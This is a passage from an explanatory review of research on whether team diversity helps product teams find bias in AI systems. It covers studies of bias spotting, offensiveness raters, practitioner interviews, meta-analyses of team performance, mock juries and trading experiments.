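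Participants based many of their attempts on their own lives. One man, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he had the system play a parent interviewing a tutor. An outsider might not have thought of that scene, but the study included no outsiders, so it can't show whether they would have found fewer harmful replies or just different ones. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (r = 0.49). They may have been better at finding harmful replies, but because they judged their own results, they may equally have been quicker to call a reply harmful.

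### How serious a fault seems

Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) did compare groups, with a much larger sample, in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*. They showed 2,179 people in the United States image search results that earlier work had identified as biased, and asked them to rate how harmful the bias was on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share of each group that rated the results at least somewhat harmful.

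| Search results | Not male | Male | Not heterosexual | Heterosexual | Not white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" or "professor style", showing only men | 69.1% | 45.2% | 67.1% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| "Weddings" or "romantic couples", showing only heterosexual couples | 41.6% | 23.5% | 47.2% | 27.7% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| "Babies" or "CEO", showing only white people | 74.5% | 56.0% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 66.2% |

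Participants who weren't male were more likely to call all three kinds of result harmful, including those about race and sexual orientation. This looks more like a general concern about bias than special insight into faults that affect their own group. Participants who weren't white were no more likely than white participants to see harm, even when a search for babies returned only white babies. Kingsley and colleagues had expected the opposite and aren't sure why. Their non-white category pools several racial groups, so it could hide a difference between, say, Black and Asian participants.

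The study's hypotheses are about who is "more likely to detect" bias, but the researchers asked participants about severity. They also read 108 explanations from people who had rated a result as harmless. Ten of these people thought the results simply reflected society, and 47 thought the search engine was working as it should. Some of them may have noticed the imbalance without considering it harmful. Another 31 thought the results were already diverse enough, often because they had considered only race, and they are more likely to have missed the imbalance.

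The study can't measure false alarms well because its unbiased searches were for trees and flowers, so someone who found harm in every set of pictures of people would have appeared highly accurate.

The gender gap is large for this kind of research, but ratings varied far more within each gender than between them. For the doctor and professor searches, participants who weren't male had about 1.9 times the odds of giving a higher rating, after adjustment for experience of discrimination and other factors. By a standard conversion, that is about 0.36 standard deviations, so gender accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in ratings. If one man and one woman rated the same results differently, the woman's rating would be higher about 60% of the time. A manager who added one woman to a team of men to get a more critical view could therefore easily get a less critical one.

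People who said they faced discrimination more often also gave higher ratings to all three kinds of result, as did people with friends or relatives from marginalised genders or sexual orientations. Familiarity with technology made no significant difference to the ratings.

### Who rates offensive text

Developers train filters on text that paid raters have labeled offensive or harmless, so the choice of raters can directly affect a product. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) describes one widely used dataset whose raters were 82% white and 4% Black. If three raters drawn at random from that pool judged each post and the majority decided, about 12% of posts would have at least one Black rater, but only 0.5% would have a Black majority. Even if the pool were 13% Black, like the US population, only about 5% of posts would have a Black majority. A representative pool would therefore do little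 for a minority's view if a simple majority still decided.

The makeup of a group of raters matters only if different groups disagree. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) tested this with POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 ratings by 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, according to TDWI's *Research Warns of AI Bias* (2023). Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than the middle-aged. Men and women didn't differ significantly. Gender did make a clear difference to the image-search ratings, while race didn't raise them, so a group that is more critical of one kind of fault may not be more critical of another.

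Differences between individuals can be more striking than differences between groups. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people who rated the safety of AI-generated images could also leave comments. Men left an average of 8.8 comments and women 8.1, and Black raters left about one more than other raters. The number varied unevenly from person to person, and the researchers considered none of the demographic differences large.

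Raters from the group under discussion can flag different content than other raters do. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on stereotypes in which members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a way to use such differences without hiring new raters for every post. The researchers trained a model to predict how each individual would rate a text, then flagged texts on which the targeted group would probably disagree with the majority. Their model was 22% better than the baseline at predicting the targeted group's combined rating. They also stress that members of a group disagree with one another, so one person's view is a poor substitute for the group's.

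A higher offensiveness rating isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no test for offensiveness comparable to the blood test doctors can use to check an oximeter. Giving more weight to the targeted group's ratings is a decision about whose judgement should count. It is a reasonable decision, since the group's members are the people the text would hurt. The same argument doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether a face recognition system falsely matches Black women more often, because the right answer doesn't depend on who does the counting.

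### From volunteers to colleagues

Access to data gives members of a product team a great advantage over the people in these studies. In a workshop run by DeVos and colleagues, participants tried to work out whether YouTube's recommendations for would-be game developers favoured men. They couldn't tell without knowing the user's age, gender, search history and advertising settings. An employee with the right access could look these up, or repeat the test on thousands of accounts, and so could measure an error rate that people outside the company could only suspect.

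However, employees may have less time than the students in Deng and colleagues' study, who took more than 12 minutes on average to file a first report and tried about five sets of descriptions for each report they filed. The students were in a session set aside for finding harms and had instructions to look for them. An engineer with a deadline has no such session or instructions unless a manager provides them.

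Somebody with authority also has to believe the report. Deng and colleagues had 84 other people check the students' reports, and on average about 80% of the checkers understood why the student thought the pictures were harmful. In a few cases, most checkers didn't understand, although every member of the research team did. The researchers suspect that these reports came from students whose groups had few members among the checkers. Several AI developers who saw the results said they would prioritise harms that surprised other users, and one noted that these could attract media attention. If developers set priorities this way, a harm that only the affected group recognises could go unfixed for a long time.

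Looking for insults to one's own group can also be distressing. Kim and colleagues' participants reported sharply more distress and negative feelings, and came to believe that others saw their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. But five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the study had excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma. Participants could also stop at any time and still receive full pay, while an employee may not feel able to stop.

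Kingsley and colleagues suggest sharing this work with people outside the affected group who have experienced discrimination or know a lot about bias. Their results support using these people to judge how serious a known fault is. Because the survey was about known faults, it can't show whether they would also notice faults that nobody had pointed out.

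## Interviews and surveys of product teams

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, people who build commercial software have deadlines and products to ship. Interviews with them can show how faults are discovered at work and what happens to those faults afterwards. But interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell, and they rarely include a comparison team.

### Four AI projects in one company

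*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports what 25 people on four AI projects said about bias and diversity. Two of the three researchers also worked on the student-pair experiment with the loan system. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, a language-model tool for education, and face recognition for a cosmetics company. The participants all worked for one software company with about 1,200 employees in Brazil and Portugal. Sixteen were men, eight were women and one was non-binary. Twenty were white, four were mixed-race and one was Black. Two had disabilities.

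The researchers sorted the answers into six roles that diversity plays. The table gives one of the more concrete examples for each.

| Role of diversity | Example | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting bias from more perspectives | A deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product | Incident |
| Bringing empathy | Working with people from other backgrounds made developers think about users' lives | General impression |
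| Addressing systemic discrimination | A team without racial diversity could be slow to notice that computer vision misreads dark skin | Belief |
| Making fairer decisions | Planning to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions led to fairer training data | Incident, with little detail |
| Combining expertise | A team revised its data to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin | Incident, but the paper doesn't say who noticed the gap |
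| Acting as a safeguard | Fairness reviews had more substance when the group was diverse | General impression |

The deaf colleague is the strongest example. One participant said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another said that without deaf people, the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem. If they meant the sign-language translator, the deaf colleague was also an expert on what the product was for. Paid deaf testers might have taught the company the same things, though probably later.

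The evidence on dark skin is much weaker. One of the projects was face recognition for a cosmetics company, which could easily have worked worse on darker skin, but the paper describes no case of a dark-skinned team member catching such a fault. Most of the other evidence is opinion. Of the 15 quotations in the paper's summary of the six roles, only the one about the deaf colleague changing the work plainly describes something that happened. Most of the others are about what diverse teams can do or what might go wrong without them.

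De Souza Santos and colleagues describe their questions as neutral, but in the interview guide they ask for examples of diversity helping to identify and to mitigate bias, and not for an example of it making no difference. If a team had found three faults through a member's own experience and seven through routine tests, an interviewer who asked only how diversity had helped would hear about the first three.

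The participants also knew that the researchers could identify them, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. None reported any conflict related to diversity, although other studies of software teams have found it. The recordings reportedly total 4 hours and 49 minutes, which may just be a reporting error. Even excluding the three people who answered in writing, 22 interviews at the shortest reported length of 23 minutes would have taken more than eight hours.

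The study is good evidence that a colleague's experience can change a design, and it shows one way this happens. It can't show how often this happens or whether a less diverse team would have done worse. In a better interview, researchers would ask each team to list the last ten faults in its product and who found them before mentioning diversity.

### How faults usually come to light

An older study asked about faults more generally. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 others who worked on machine learning products. Interviewees often said their teams learned of serious problems from customer complaints or, worse, from the press. An engineer working on image classification said that after release, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if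 someone raises hell online".

In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team, despite running user studies, often found serious problems only after release. Among those asked whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem, 49% said yes. Of the rest of that group, 80% suspected there might be problems they hadn't detected.

The interviews probably exaggerate the role of the press, because Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias. The survey reached a wider group, but it also relied partly on the researchers' contacts. Both are about eight years old, so the percentages may not describe current practice.

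Some teams did find faults themselves. One noticed that its image captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and a developer credited the discovery to a well-designed set of test images. The team designed the set by discussing what might go wrong, so its members' backgrounds could have influenced what they tested. But the same developer said that no one on the team knew about every type of bias, especially across cultures. A few companies asked about fairness in job interviews to find people who were good at spotting bias. This selects for the skill directly instead of using identity as a sign of it.

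User studies could miss faults that affect only one group because the studies were small. A researcher working on chatbots said her team could recruit only eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up 13% of the recruitment pool, a random sample of ten has about a 25% chance of including nobody from that group.

In another case, the team knew about the fault but lacked the knowledge to fix it. Customers complained that an image captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. A developer explained that adding more pictures sounded easy, and that he or she could have checked pictures of Beyoncé, but nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like. After the face analysis audits, by contrast, the companies' existing engineers seem to have fixed most of the fault.

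A Taiwanese colleague would have helped with Taiwan but perhaps not with other countries. Holstein and colleagues therefore call more diverse recruitment "helpful yet insufficient" for products sold worldwide and suggest that companies also bring in outside experts for particular tasks.

Recent interviews suggest that many companies still have no regular way to find these faults. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) found that testing for bias was typically informal and began with an individual's interest, not a company requirement. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners in several countries, found that concerns about fairness often arose early, from data that was unrepresentative, poorly labelled or missing some groups.

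Team composition should matter more when testing depends on individual interest. An engineer whose own group is missing from the data may be more likely to ask for a test, but nobody has to ask if the company requires testing by group. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) makes a related argument about the whole field: some powerful institutions confronted bias only because people from marginalised communities, such as Raji and Buolamwini, forced them to. This is an opinion supported by prominent examples, and Raji and Buolamwini did not work for the companies they audited.

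### Why known problems go unfixed

Many teams can't measure a suspected gap because they don't know which users belong to which group. Holstein and colleagues report that schools in the United States are often not allowed to share pupils' race or sex with companies that make educational software. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. Such a tool could create a false gap or hide a real one. If it sorts people into two equal groups but puts 20% of each in the wrong one, a true gap of 10 percentage points in error rates will look like a gap of 6.

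Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) surveyed 61 AI practitioners in late 2024 for *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, and 49% named the lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge. The most commonly reported practice for making datasets diverse and inclusive was anonymising them (62%). Anonymising protects privacy, but it can remove the details a team needs to test how well a product works for each group.

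A team member who notices a fault may also have to prove that it is not a one-off. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that showing coworkers a hundred examples of a severe problem would make it much easier to get them to accept and solve it. One person's bad experience is unlikely to provide that many, so the team would still need a test.

Teams then need time, money and a reason to act. Only 21% of Holstein's respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none. One developer complained of waiting two weeks to learn whether additional data had been enough, and said that even when a change improved the measurements, some users noticed the product had become worse for them. Several teams therefore preferred small local fixes, such as blocking particular outputs, but these sometimes harmed other groups.

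Responsibility is also often unclear. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 54% of respondents named the lack of clear guidelines as a challenge, and 41% said rules were enforced inconsistently across teams. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), based on 22 interviews, found that practitioners struggled to apply academic definitions of fairness and lacked tools suited to industry. Teams that agree fairness matters may therefore not know what result would justify delaying a release.

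Employees who try to fill these gaps may get little credit. Holstein and colleagues found that people often worked on fairness on their own time and initiative, and most interviewees said their companies didn't generally reward it. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) calls coordinating such work between departments "invisible labor" and recommends counting it in performance targets. It also cites earlier research in which colleagues came to see designers who raised these concerns as a "blocker".

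Advocates and critics of diversity programmes both worry that this work falls mainly on minority staff. That is plausible, since a company may expect its few Black engineers to check every product for racial bias on top of their normal jobs. But the interviews by Holstein and colleagues don't compare the burden by race or sex, and *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) notes little research on the experiences of under-represented people who work in AI. Companies could find out by recording who does the work and how long it takes.

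### What practitioners believe and value

Many people who build AI believe in representation. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 67% of respondents said that diverse and inclusive teams help reduce bias, while 10% saw little or no effect. 87% said that diverse data reduces bias. These figures measure opinions, and people interested in diversity were probably more likely to answer.

The survey is also too small to show who the sceptics are, since ten per cent of 61 respondents is about six people. The paper notes that 67% of those who saw little effect from diverse teams were men, but men made up 67% of all respondents, so they were no more sceptical than other respondents.

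A larger survey tested whether groups have different priorities. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) questioned 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 online workers and 175 AI practitioners. After removing people who failed attention checks, they analysed responses from 516, 607 and 140 respectively. Participants rated how important values such as fairness, safety and performance were in an AI system, then chose which should come first when two conflicted.

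The table shows the main differences in standard deviations, adjusted for politics, education and other characteristics. A positive number means that the group rated the value higher or leaned more towards fairness.

| Comparison | Importance of fairness | Importance of performance | Fairness over performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Black respondents, compared with white | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
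| AI practitioners, compared with the public | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, nor is the practitioners' lower rating of performance. Women and Black respondents rated both fairness and performance higher. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect that adding women or Black people to a team would change its decision when fairness and performance conflict, though it might lead the team to take both more seriously.

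Practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, but they were more likely to include it when choosing their five most important values from a list of 12. They also gave lower ratings to values in general, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the smaller shares of women and Black people among the practitioners explain about 15% of that gap. Only about three of the practitioners (2.2%) were Black, so the survey can't show whether Black practitioners differ from their colleagues. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not represent the profession.

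Politics predicted the choice between fairness and performance better than sex or race did. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness first. People who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, though they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy. This counts against assuming that someone who has suffered discrimination will make a particular trade-off at work.

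A company may be able to influence these attitudes without changing whom it hires. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, randomly assigned 263 American programmers to a narrative that either stressed or played down people's responsibility for technology. Programmers who strongly favoured equality between groups said they intended to correct bias whichever narrative they were given. Those more comfortable with hierarchy expressed stronger intentions after the narrative that stressed responsibility. The random assignment is a strength, but the experiment measured intentions, and programmers with good intentions may still face the obstacles that Holstein's interviewees described.

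### Does the incident record implicate team composition?

Advocates also cite databases of AI failures. In *AI for All*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024) reviewed reports in two public databases and classed an incident as related to diversity and inclusion if it affected people and explicitly involved a trait such as race, sex, age, disability or location. They found 189 such incidents out of 551 in one database (34%) and 144 out of 310 in the other (46%). Race was the most common trait in both.

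The "almost half" figure in Bano and Zowghi's 2026 article appears to come from this review, but it fits only the second database. The share across both samples is 39%, though some incidents may appear in both. The classification also required judgement. When a second researcher independently checked the first 100 incidents, the two disagreed on 26 before discussion.

More importantly, the review did not record who was on the teams. It counted incidents by the trait involved, whatever caused the failure. A scam that used a cloned voice to rob elderly people would count even if the software worked as intended and half its makers were over 70. The databases name the companies alleged to have built or used a system, but that doesn't show who was on a particular team.

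In their article, Bano and Zowghi attribute the harms partly to neglect of diversity and inclusion during design and development. Shams and colleagues are more cautious. They call their classification a first step towards identifying causes, say it must be accompanied by a thorough causal analysis, and acknowledge that some failures may be ordinary software bugs.

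## Team composition and the quality of decisions

Databases of AI failures don't record who made the product. Researchers who study work groups know who was on each team, but they usually measure performance by profits, supervisors' ratings or, for sports teams, the share of games won. Their results are direct evidence about the strong form of the claim, but less direct evidence about faults that affect one group.

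### The average across 615 reports

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations between team diversity and performance from 615 reports. The journal accepted their plan before they began collecting data, which made it harder to choose an analysis based on the result it gave. They counted education as cognitive diversity, so their job-related category covers only function and length of service.

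| Kind of diversity | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Share of variation in performance | Range of the middle 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic (such as sex, race, age) | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | 0.02% | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive (such as education, values, personality) | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | 0.04% | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related (function, length of service) | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | 0.18% | −0.150 to 0.233 |

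All three average correlations are positive but tiny. The correlation for demographic diversity is 0.014, which means it accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in performance. If two teams were picked at random, the more demographically diverse one would have performed better about 50.4% of the time. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, and all three averages were significantly below that threshold.

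Gender and nationality had small positive links with performance, while age and race or ethnicity had no significant link. The evidence on race is more limited than the size of the review suggests, because only 9% of the demographic results, or about 100 correlations, concerned race. Wallrich and colleagues speculate that the link for gender may come from recruiting talented people whom other employers overlook. If so, the gain would come from hiring better individuals rather than from mixing the sexes.

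Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, but research and development teams are a better guide to product teams. The average correlation across all kinds of diversity was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. It was 0.056 for creative and innovative work and 0.020 for other outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.058 accounts for only 0.3% of the variation, and the link for demographic diversity was no stronger in research and development teams or in creative work. The gain in research and development came mainly from job-related diversity, which is an argument for putting a designer and a tester on a team of engineers.

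People's ratings of team performance had a more negative link with demographic diversity, and a more positive link with job-related diversity, than objective measures did. With objective measures, both kinds of diversity had an average correlation of 0.025 with performance. The apparent advantage of job-related diversity may therefore come partly from how people see such teams.

The average for demographic diversity may be slightly too high. A statistical model suggested that only 32% of the expected significant negative results had been published, though the uncertainty is large (13% to 73%). Researchers may have been reluctant to publish results that reflected badly on diversity, or journals to accept them. Studies designed to test the effect of diversity also reported more positive correlations than studies that included it only as background information, so reading only the first kind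 would give too favourable an impression.

### Effects that a near-zero average can hide

Diversity can matter even when the average correlation is near zero. If half of all teams had a correlation of 0.2 and the other half −0.2, the average would be zero although diversity mattered in every team. The last column of the table shows a wide spread of this kind. If the true correlations for demographic diversity follow a bell curve, about 28% are above 0.1 and about 22% are below −0.1.

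A manager could use this spread only by knowing in advance which teams would benefit. Wallrich and colleagues tested many conditions, including how complex the task was, how long the team had existed and how much its members depended on each other. None of the conditions they had chosen in advance explained as much as 5% of the differences between results. They had also planned to test two conditions that theorists consider among the most important, whether members felt safe to speak up and whether the organisation valued diversity, but too few studies reported either.

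Differences between samples of teams contributed only 1.7% of the variance, so the spread also doesn't seem to come from some organisations having learned to benefit from diversity. Nearly all the rest of the variance came from differences between individual results, which can involve different traits or measures of performance for the same teams.

Most of the studies are also observational, so other differences between companies could create or hide a correlation. For example, a struggling company might bring in outsiders to rescue it, which would make diversity look harmful. Wallrich and colleagues argue that a strong causal effect should still produce a visible correlation. That is reasonable for a general effect on performance, since other influences would have to hide it in hundreds of different settings.

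The small correlation that Wallrich and colleagues found does not show whether having a member from a particular group helps a team catch faults that affect that group. Suppose that one product in 20 has such a fault, that missing it lowers the product's overall score by one standard deviation, and that having a member from the affected group raises the chance of catching it by 45 percentage points. The average benefit across all products would then be 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 standard deviations. If half the teams had such a member, the correlation between having one and performing well would be about 0.011. A correlation as small as the one they found could therefore result from an effect that is very valuable to the affected users, or from no effect on such faults.

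Another difficulty is that these studies often measure diversity in a way that differs from representation. The most common measure, the Blau index, is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each group. A team of eight with one Black and seven white members scores 1 − (1/8)² − (7/8)² = 0.22, and so does a team with seven Black members and one white member. An all-white team and an all-Black team both score zero, though the all-Black team would have noticed that HP's webcam didn't follow Black faces. The index is useful for testing the theory that variety improves decisions, but it doesn't measure whether a team includes the people a product is likely to fail.

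Correlations can also miss curved relationships. Diversity might help up to a point and then cause trouble, or a lone minority member might contribute less than two or three would. Of the 534 English-language reports in the review, only 33 tested for a curve, and only one of those properly checked whether the effect changed direction.

### Earlier reviews

Wallrich and colleagues list 11 earlier meta-analyses, most of which also found weak links. Job-related diversity usually had a small positive correlation with performance, such as 0.05 in a 2012 review by van Dijk and colleagues. The correlation for demographic diversity was usually near zero or slightly negative, at −0.02 in the same review. A few results were larger. For innovation, Hülsheger and colleagues (2009) found 0.15 for job-related diversity and −0.13 for background diversity, but from only 23 correlations. Stahl and colleagues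 (2010) found that cultural diversity was associated with more creativity (0.16) but not with better performance overall.

A 2009 review by Joshi and Roh found that mixing sexes and ethnic groups had a more negative effect in industries where most workers were alike. Software companies with few women or Black engineers might gain the most from a wider range of users' experience, but this finding suggests they could also be the worst at using it. The review covered only 39 studies, however.

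Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, did not find the pattern expected if the weak averages were due to the benefits and harms of diversity cancelling out. Under the categorization-elaboration model, that explanation requires diversity to increase both the sharing and discussion of information, which helps performance, and division into subgroups, which harms it. They used 218 studies to estimate how six kinds of diversity affected these two processes, and how each process affected performance. Ethnic diversity had a weak negative link with the discussion of information, and no other kind of diversity was significantly related to either process.

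Other reviewers give reasons to keep the explanation for now. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and did find that demographically diverse teams divided more along social lines. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, a systematic review, found that many studies measure something different from what the theory describes. For example, a questionnaire about how often colleagues talk wouldn't show whether they had thought through what they heard.

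### Mock juries

An experiment can show more clearly than a survey whether composition changes how a group thinks. *On racial diversity and group decision making* (Sommers, 2006) compared 14 all-white mock juries with 15 that each had four white and two Black members. Most participants were on jury duty at a Michigan courthouse. Each jury watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had an hour to reach a verdict.

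| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Facts of the case discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| False statements about the case | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Issues raised that concerned race | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The mixed juries covered more facts largely because they talked for longer, and they covered slightly fewer facts per minute. But time can't explain the difference in accuracy, since the mixed juries made fewer false statements even though they talked for longer. Sommers couldn't compare verdicts because only one of the 29 juries convicted.

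The Black jurors accounted for only part of the improvement. White jurors on mixed juries each introduced an average of 5.3 facts and made 0.7 false statements, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 false statements for white jurors on all-white juries. Sommers randomly assigned white jurors to the two kinds of jury, so this comparison is good evidence that the presence of Black jurors changed how carefully white jurors worked.

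After watching the video but before discussing the case, 34% of white jurors on mixed juries privately favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 51% on all-white juries. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice. The fall in false statements was clearly an improvement, but the shift in votes may not have been, because nobody in the experiment knew whether the defendant was guilty.

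Sommers also tested a simpler way to prompt the same concern. Before the trial, half the juries answered questions about racism in the legal system, and the others answered neutral questions. The questions about racism reduced initial guilty votes from 47% to 34% but had no reliable effect on the content of the discussions.

In all five all-white juries that mentioned racism, somebody objected that it wasn't relevant. This happened in only two of the nine mixed juries that mentioned it. A product team that reacted like the all-white juries might dismiss a report that its camera fails on dark skin. Sommers put two Black people on each mixed jury because a lone dissenter is more likely to keep quiet. Many product teams have only one Black member or none, so his results may not apply to them.

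The experiment was also small, with about 15 juries of each kind. It was likely to detect a difference only if it was larger than one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of research. Small experiments that find a significant difference tend to overestimate it. The defendant's race also gave white jurors an obvious reason to think about prejudice, which engineers choosing a battery wouldn't have.

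When Sommers discussed his work on jury diversity in a 2012 interview, Carlton Fields' *Rating the Performance of Diverse Juries*, few others had studied the subject. Bergold and Kovera published another jury study in 2022. An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, cites both studies and urges communities to make juries as diverse as possible.

### A newcomer from another group

Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale found a similar effect without any difference in race. They gave groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority a murder mystery to solve. About five minutes into the discussion, a fourth person joined from either the same house or a different one. In some groups the newcomer already agreed with one of the members, and in others with none of them.

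Groups with an outsider named the right suspect about 60% of the time, compared with about 29% for groups with another insider. The outsiders contributed no more new ideas than the insiders did, and Kellogg School (2009), where Phillips worked, presented the result as a benefit beyond the new ideas newcomers bring. According to Liljenquist, quoted by BYU News, the "mere presence" of someone socially distinct could shake up the group. For instance, a member who agreed with an outsider had a reason to explain that opinion to friends who might otherwise have assumed they all agreed. Although groups with an outsider did better, they were less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less effectively.

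This experiment is stronger evidence for mixed teams in general than for representation. The benefit came from the newcomer being an outsider to the team, regardless of what the newcomer knew. By the same reasoning, an engineer from another department might improve a product review as much as one of the people the product fails. The effect could also fade as the newcomer becomes familiar, which an experiment lasting less than an hour couldn't test.

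### Trading markets

In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) studied people who made decisions separately but could see what others did. According to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*, 180 people with training in business or finance traded shares for real money in groups of six. That makes 30 markets, some in Southeast Asia and some in North America. In half of them, every trader belonged to the local majority, and in the other half at least one came from an ethnic minority.

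The traders saw one another beforehand, but they traded anonymously by computer and couldn't talk. They had all the information they needed to calculate what a share was worth. A bubble formed when they paid much more than that anyway.

Prices fitted the true values 58% better in the ethnically mixed markets. The difference was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, which implies average scores of roughly 0.5 for uniform markets and 0.8 for mixed ones. Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept an inflated price, and their errors were more alike. Levine and colleagues think people trusted the judgement of their own ethnic group too readily. Apfelbaum said in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the result was more about "the perils of homogeneity than the virtues of diversity".

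Cowgill and colleagues found that programs written by men tended to share errors, and Levine and colleagues found the same among traders of one ethnicity. The causes seem to differ, though. The programmers worked alone, so they must have made similar errors independently, whereas the traders appear to have copied each other. A product team could reduce copying without hiring anyone, for example by having each member write down the faults they see before the team discusses them.

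In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Varma (2014) objected that the mixed markets differed from the uniform ones both in being diverse and in including minority traders, because no market consisted entirely of minority traders. If minority students who go into finance are unusually talented, their skill could explain the result. He also noted that uniform markets in Southeast Asia did better than mixed ones in North America, so who took part evidently mattered a great deal.

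Levine and colleagues have a partial answer. They tested every trader's pricing skill before trading began and found almost no difference between the two kinds of market. However, they scored each group as a whole, which might not reveal one exceptional trader, and one trader can influence prices considerably in a market of six. Adding markets of only minority traders would settle the question.

The second site serves as a replication, but the same team ran it, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Similar findings have replicated poorly. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 17 findings from four other studies of experimental markets, with 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 originally significant findings replicated, and the average effect was 2.9% of the original size. Eckel and Füllbrunn (2015)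 had reported in *Thar SHE Blows?* that markets with more women traders had smaller bubbles, and this was one of the findings that failed to replicate. Levine's result could still be right, but an effect this large from 30 markets needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

### Random assignment in companies and classrooms

Experiments in which teams do real work for weeks or months are more relevant to product teams than hour-long laboratory experiments. Sander Hoogendoorn, Hessel Oosterbeek and Mirjam van Praag studied Dutch business students who set up and ran small companies as part of their course. They varied the share of women in each team and otherwise assigned students at random. Teams with equal numbers of men and women had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by men. The researchers looked for explanations, such as complementary skills or better monitoring of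 one another's work, but found no strong evidence for any.

Hoogendoorn and van Praag also varied the ethnic mix of teams, using 550 students in 45 companies. Moderate ethnic diversity made no difference to business results, but once most of a team came from ethnic minorities, more diversity was associated with better results. An ordinary correlation would not show this pattern, though with only 45 companies its shape is uncertain. Student companies also have few customers, and their sales depend on pricing and effort as well as product quality.

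Other field experiments have produced conflicting results. *Team diversity and individual performance* (2020) reports no short-term effect of diversity on team performance. Shan (2026), in *Gender Diversity Improves Performance but Reinforces Gendered Roles*, found that mixing men and women improved performance, but also that women did more of the coordinating and asked more questions, while men competed and explained. In an online experiment where teams of four solved business problems by audio chat, all-male teams did best, apparently because they talked more. The effect of adding women may therefore depend on whether the task rewards coordination or how much people talk.

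A similar division of roles could weaken a product team's ability to find faults. A woman may notice that a voice assistant often misunderstands women, but if she spends the meeting coordinating the discussion, her colleagues may never hear about it. Asking why nobody has measured the assistant's errors by sex could prompt the team to do so.

*Diversity and Team Performance in a Kenyan Organization* (2021) describes an experiment that separated three relationships that most studies mix together. A non-profit organisation randomly assigned door-to-door canvassers a teammate, a supervisor and a list of people to visit. Teammates from different ethnic groups performed worse than teammates from the same group. Canvassers often performed better when their supervisor was from a different group. Sharing an ethnicity with the people they visited made no difference to their performance.

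The last result counts against the idea that workers automatically do better work when they match the people they serve. But a canvasser has a set task and can learn what people think by talking to them, whereas an engineer may never meet a user. The negative result for mixed pairs agrees with Lyons's experiment, in which teamwork reduced the output of pairs of programmers from different countries.

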